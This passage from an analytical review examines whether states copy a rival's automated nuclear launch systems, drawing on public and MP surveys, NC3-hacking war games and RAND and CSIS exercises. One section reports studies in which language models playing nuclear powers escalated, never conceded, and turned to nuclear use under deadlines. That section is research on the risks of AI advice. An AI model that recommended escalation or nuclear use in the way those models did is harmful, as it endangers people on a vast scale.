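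Schwartz and Horowitz expected an automated threat to alarm the British public into supporting a stronger defence. In the first study, an automated threat did not significantly increase the threat people saw from Russia or their support for military spending, or reduce their support for nuclear disarmament, compared with a threat that Putin controlled. They think opinions had little room to move because any open nuclear threat already alarmed people. Also, with about 400 people in each group, a real shift of less than about seven points could easily have gone undetected.

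*Out of the Loop* helps explain this result. Everyone in the first study began with a vaguer threat, in which Putin warned NATO off without mentioning nuclear weapons. At that point, 35 per cent thought it more likely than not that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning. After an open nuclear threat of either kind, 56 per cent did. Open threats also raised support for a significant increase in defence spending and reduced support for disarmament. People reacted to the nuclear threat, and automation added little to their wish for more weapons.

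None of the studies measured support for automating Britain's own launches. Support for more military spending doesn't show support for automation, since a voter might have wanted more submarines, or might have favoured automation without any increase in spending. The experiments therefore provide evidence about why a state might automate first, but almost none about whether other states would copy it.

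In their essay, Schwartz and Horowitz advise NATO countries not to copy a rival's automated system. They call a stronger second strike the surest protection against being trapped by an automated threat, and expect it to reduce the temptation to automate for defence. They suggest announcing in advance that a government caught building such a system will face penalties such as sanctions. They also suggest seeking a binding ban on automated launch, even though it might be impossible to verify, and want NATO to rehearse its response in war games.

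The advice about a second strike fits the defensive motive better than the coercive one. Britain's submarines did not stop MPs from becoming more cautious, and it isn't clear why a few more submarines would. Stronger conventional forces in Estonia would address the coercive threat more directly, because they would make an invasion less likely to succeed before NATO had to decide whether to send aircraft.

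### Learning that a rival has the weapon

Horowitz had studied something closer to matching ten years earlier, but with non-nuclear weapons. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) examined American attitudes to autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without further human intervention. Americans became more supportive when they learned that other countries were developing such weapons, or that the weapons would protect American troops. In a lecture quoted in the Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz said that people's moral qualms "go away" when they hear that adversaries already have the technology.

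*How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Carpenter, 2016) criticised Horowitz's study. Carpenter's own 2013 survey had found that most Americans, including most military personnel, opposed autonomous weapons, and that those who were unsure leaned towards caution. She pointed out that Horowitz had prompted some respondents to assume that the weapons would protect troops and work better than the alternatives. *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) replied that Carpenter's survey had been the starting point for Horowitz's.

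Carpenter's objection applies less to the question about rivals. Whether autonomous weapons would protect troops is disputed, so asking respondents to assume that they would partly settles the question being studied. A rival's programme, by contrast, is a fact that a government could truthfully announce. But survey respondents see that fact without the replies that opponents would immediately make in a real debate, such as that the rival's system was unreliable or that the country had better ways to respond.

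*AI on the Battlefield*, a newer survey of 2,500 Americans, tested the effect again now that people know more about AI. Learning that rivals were already developing lethal autonomous weapons still raised support for them. Learning that allies were developing them also raised support, which fear of a rival can't explain. Some people may find a weapon more acceptable once other countries have it. If so, part of the apparent pressure to match a rival would exist even if only allies had the weapon.

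Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* describes a recent experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Rosendorf, Smetana and their co-authors varied whether the weapons would be used against a terrorist group or an aggressive state, which made no significant difference to support. People responded to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target, in much the same way in all four countries. This doesn't contradict the American findings, because an enemy's identity is separate from the weapons it has. But it suggests that the risk of mistakes could matter to the public at least as much as the nature of the threat.

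Someone might accept a robot that shoots at soldiers but reject a machine that launches nuclear missiles, because a mistake by the first might kill a few people, while a mistake by the second could kill millions. Public opinion also matters less for nuclear command, where governments can add software without telling the public. Greater public support would remove an obstacle to matching a rival's automation, but it would not create a need to do so.

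### War games with a vulnerable command system

The largest game on the subject, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), involved 580 players in 115 teams. Venues included the Naval War College, Stanford and sites in Norway, Thailand and Argentina. More than half of the players had at least 15 years' professional experience, though only about 16 per cent called themselves nuclear experts. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbour was trying to take a border region. In a second, more serious crisis, the neighbour had invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

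The researchers varied whether a team had an "exploit", a way to break into the neighbour's NC3 and prevent a launch, and whether it learned that the neighbour had the same ability against it. Each team faced one of these conditions, both or neither, which made four groups. The two abilities were described in nearly identical language, including a high chance of success and uncertainty about how long the effect would last.

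No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and 9 per cent did in the second. In that crisis, 21 per cent of teams that had an exploit and were safe from hacking themselves used nuclear weapons, as did 11 per cent of teams that had an exploit but were also vulnerable. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly six teams and three. None of the 50 or so teams without an exploit used nuclear weapons, but with so few teams, the true rate could be as high as about 6 per cent.

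Most of the vulnerable teams did not fire early, although many people had expected them to fire before they lost the ability to. Among players whose team was vulnerable and had no exploit, 60 per cent in the first crisis and 48 per cent in the second thought the vulnerability had made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work.

Some vulnerable teams chose automation or predelegation. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces", and another to switch its NC3 to "an autonomous level". A third gave lower commanders authority to retaliate for a successful attack on its NC3, even if no nuclear weapon had landed, and planned to tell the neighbour it had done so. Schneider and colleagues quote several such plans but do not give a total, so the game shows that experienced people may choose this response, but not how often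 they do.

These teams knew of no automated launch system on the other side, so they were not matching one. Their neighbour had a way to cut their communications, and they feared, like the Soviet Union when it built Perimeter, that an order to retaliate might not get through. The game therefore supports the view that vulnerability leads states to automate, whether or not a rival has.

The game probably also makes automation look more attractive than it would be in practice. Players had about three hours for both crises and learned that it was "unclear how to mitigate" the weakness, whereas a real government could spend years adding radio links and aircraft. Schneider and colleagues recommend networks with fewer central hubs and more routes between them, so that an attacker would be less confident of success. A later paper, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that highly centralised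 command networks are efficient but create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. It also warns that complexity raises the risk of unintended escalation, so adding links carries a risk too.

Teams in the game came closest to copying each other with the exploit. In the second crisis, a little over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Some of them faced a neighbour that had one, but others did not, so imitation can't be the whole explanation. Schneider and colleagues attribute this behaviour mainly to overconfidence in hacking. A planner who wants a capability for its own sake may later cite a rival's version as the reason for having it.

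### Games about machine speed and unknown algorithms

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a war game about machines in a conventional conflict. Players could choose how much freedom to give their autonomous systems, and they changed these settings to show resolve, which is the logic of the Estonian threat with much less at stake. The speed of the systems then led to escalation that the players hadn't intended.

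RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse at understanding human signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. The first conclusion is in tension with the British results. Automation can strengthen or weaken a threat, depending on what the people it replaces were doing. Removing people from a launch decision may make a threat more believable because nobody can lose their nerve, while removing them from a ship may make a commitment less believable because fewer lives are at risk.

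One game can show that fast machines may cause unintended escalation, but measuring how much more likely they make it would take a second set of games with the same crisis and slower machines. The game was also about conventional war, so it is relevant to nuclear automation mainly because a conventional war could become nuclear before leaders had time to think.

The CSIS report *Algorithmic Stability* (2024) came closer to varying what a rival had automated. In early 2023, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security advised an invented country, Green, in a crisis with its nuclear-armed rival, Purple. Both countries had second-strike capability. One group had an estimate of how Purple's AI compared with Green's, while the other knew that Purple used AI but not how much or where. Everything else was the same, and the organisers had scripted Purple to escalate in every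 round.

The two groups chose similar strategies and saw a similar risk of nuclear escalation. But in the last round, after Purple had attacked Green's warning radars, satellites and airfields with conventional weapons, players who didn't know Purple's capabilities chose significantly stronger conventional responses. They argued that a hard blow would make up for what they didn't know.

The absence of other differences means little because, with 14 or 15 people in each group, a study like this would reliably detect only gaps of about 50 percentage points or more in how many chose a particular option. Both groups also faced a rival with AI, so the game can't show how they would have treated a rival without it. CSIS acknowledges that it needed more players, more of them from outside the United States, and more levels of AI capability.

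The players' discussions are more useful here than the statistics. The players wanted more intelligence about where Purple used algorithms and direct talks with Purple's leaders, and they didn't demand the same AI system for themselves. Some worried that an attack on Purple's communications would leave its software working from old data and make its advice worse. CSIS similarly warns against blinding a rival so thoroughly that a dead hand takes over. It may therefore be more sensible for a country facing an automated rival to avoid attacking certain radars and cables than to automate in return.

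### Language models as players

Some researchers have replaced the human players with language models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, the two opposing models assessed the situation, predicted each other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

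The models' threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and no model ever conceded or withdrew, although some reduced their level of violence. When both sides found each other's threats credible, conflict sped up. The British MPs, who have voters, families and cities to lose, had instead moved towards backing down, which is a good reason not to treat the models as stand-ins for governments.

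Payne's results bear on what might happen if governments took advice from such models in a crisis. Deadlines greatly changed the models' behaviour. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75 per cent with one. GPT-5.2 had seemed passive without a deadline, but became willing to use nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. A military that tested its software only in exercises without time pressure could therefore be badly surprised by the software's advice in a real emergency.

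These numbers come from 9 games without a deadline and 12 with one, and a model may not make the same choice twice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios on nuclear policy to eight models and asked every version of each question five times, for about 380,000 answers. On questions about escalation, all five answers were the same only 43 per cent of the time. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for one model to 23 per cent for another. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when advising North Korea.

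All the models in both studies are older than the best ones now available, so the percentages are out of date. For a government considering whether to match a rival, the models' inconsistency matters more than the percentages. Two countries that used different models in their planning, or even the same model, could receive quite different advice about the same crisis. Copying a rival's use of AI would therefore not give a country the rival's judgement, or even consistent advice.

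### What experts expect

Experts gave opinions on this subject before most of the experiments were run. In 2018 RAND published a paper based on workshops about AI and nuclear risk. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) summarised one of the experts' main worries, that better analysis of intelligence could convince countries that their nuclear forces were vulnerable. They might then take "more drastic steps to keep up with the U.S." The experts were describing pressure on America's weaker rivals, and keeping up could equally mean building more missiles or automating a launch.

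The RAND paper also pointed out that what others believe about a country's AI can matter whether or not the capability exists. This fits the Estonian experiment, where participants reacted to a system they had only read about. Many of the experts feared that an enemy could subvert even a very capable AI. If they are right, a country that copies its rival's automation also gives that rival a new target.

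Onderco and Zutt (2021) surveyed 85 experts from around the world. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, a large majority thought that emerging technologies such as AI increase the risk of unintended nuclear escalation. If the experts had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about ten points, too small to overturn a large majority. A bigger problem is that experts read the same papers and remember the same false alarms, so 85 of them may offer far fewer than 85 independent opinions. The finding also concerns risk, and an expert who thinks automation is dangerous might still expect states to adopt it, or even think that a threatened state had no choice.

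More recent work mixes expert judgement with games. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), a study for the US State Department, used a tabletop exercise to examine the risks of putting AI into nuclear command, and urged governments to talk more with the companies that develop it. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* calls for many more games designed as experiments to test how people and machines behave together under pressure. An experiment on matching a rival's automation would be fairly cheap. It could vary whether the rival had automated its launches and whether the player's own forces would survive an attack, then let players choose among automation, more submarines, better radio links and doing nothing. Detecting a ten-point difference between two versions would take about 400 people per version, as many as in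 the first British study.

The findings are most consistent on vulnerability. Players who feared for their command links sometimes turned to automation, and the experts at RAND's workshops expected vulnerable countries to take drastic steps. The findings on uncertainty conflict. Uncertainty about whether their own weapons would work made Schneider's players more restrained, and Schwartz and Horowitz think uncertainty about Russia's automated system also restrained MPs. But CSIS's players attacked more aggressively when they knew less about their rival's AI. They were already at war, whereas the MPs could still avoid one, so uncertainty may encourage caution before fighting starts and aggression afterwards, though no study has tested this.

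Opinions also differ about accidents. The British public thought an automated system considerably more likely to launch by mistake, and most of Onderco and Zutt's experts expected new technology to raise the risk of unintended escalation. The MPs put the risk at 26 per cent with Putin in charge and 28 per cent with the machine, a difference that could be due to chance. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may trust the testing done before such a system enters service. If leaders elsewhere share that trust, fear of accidents will restrain them less than it would their voters.
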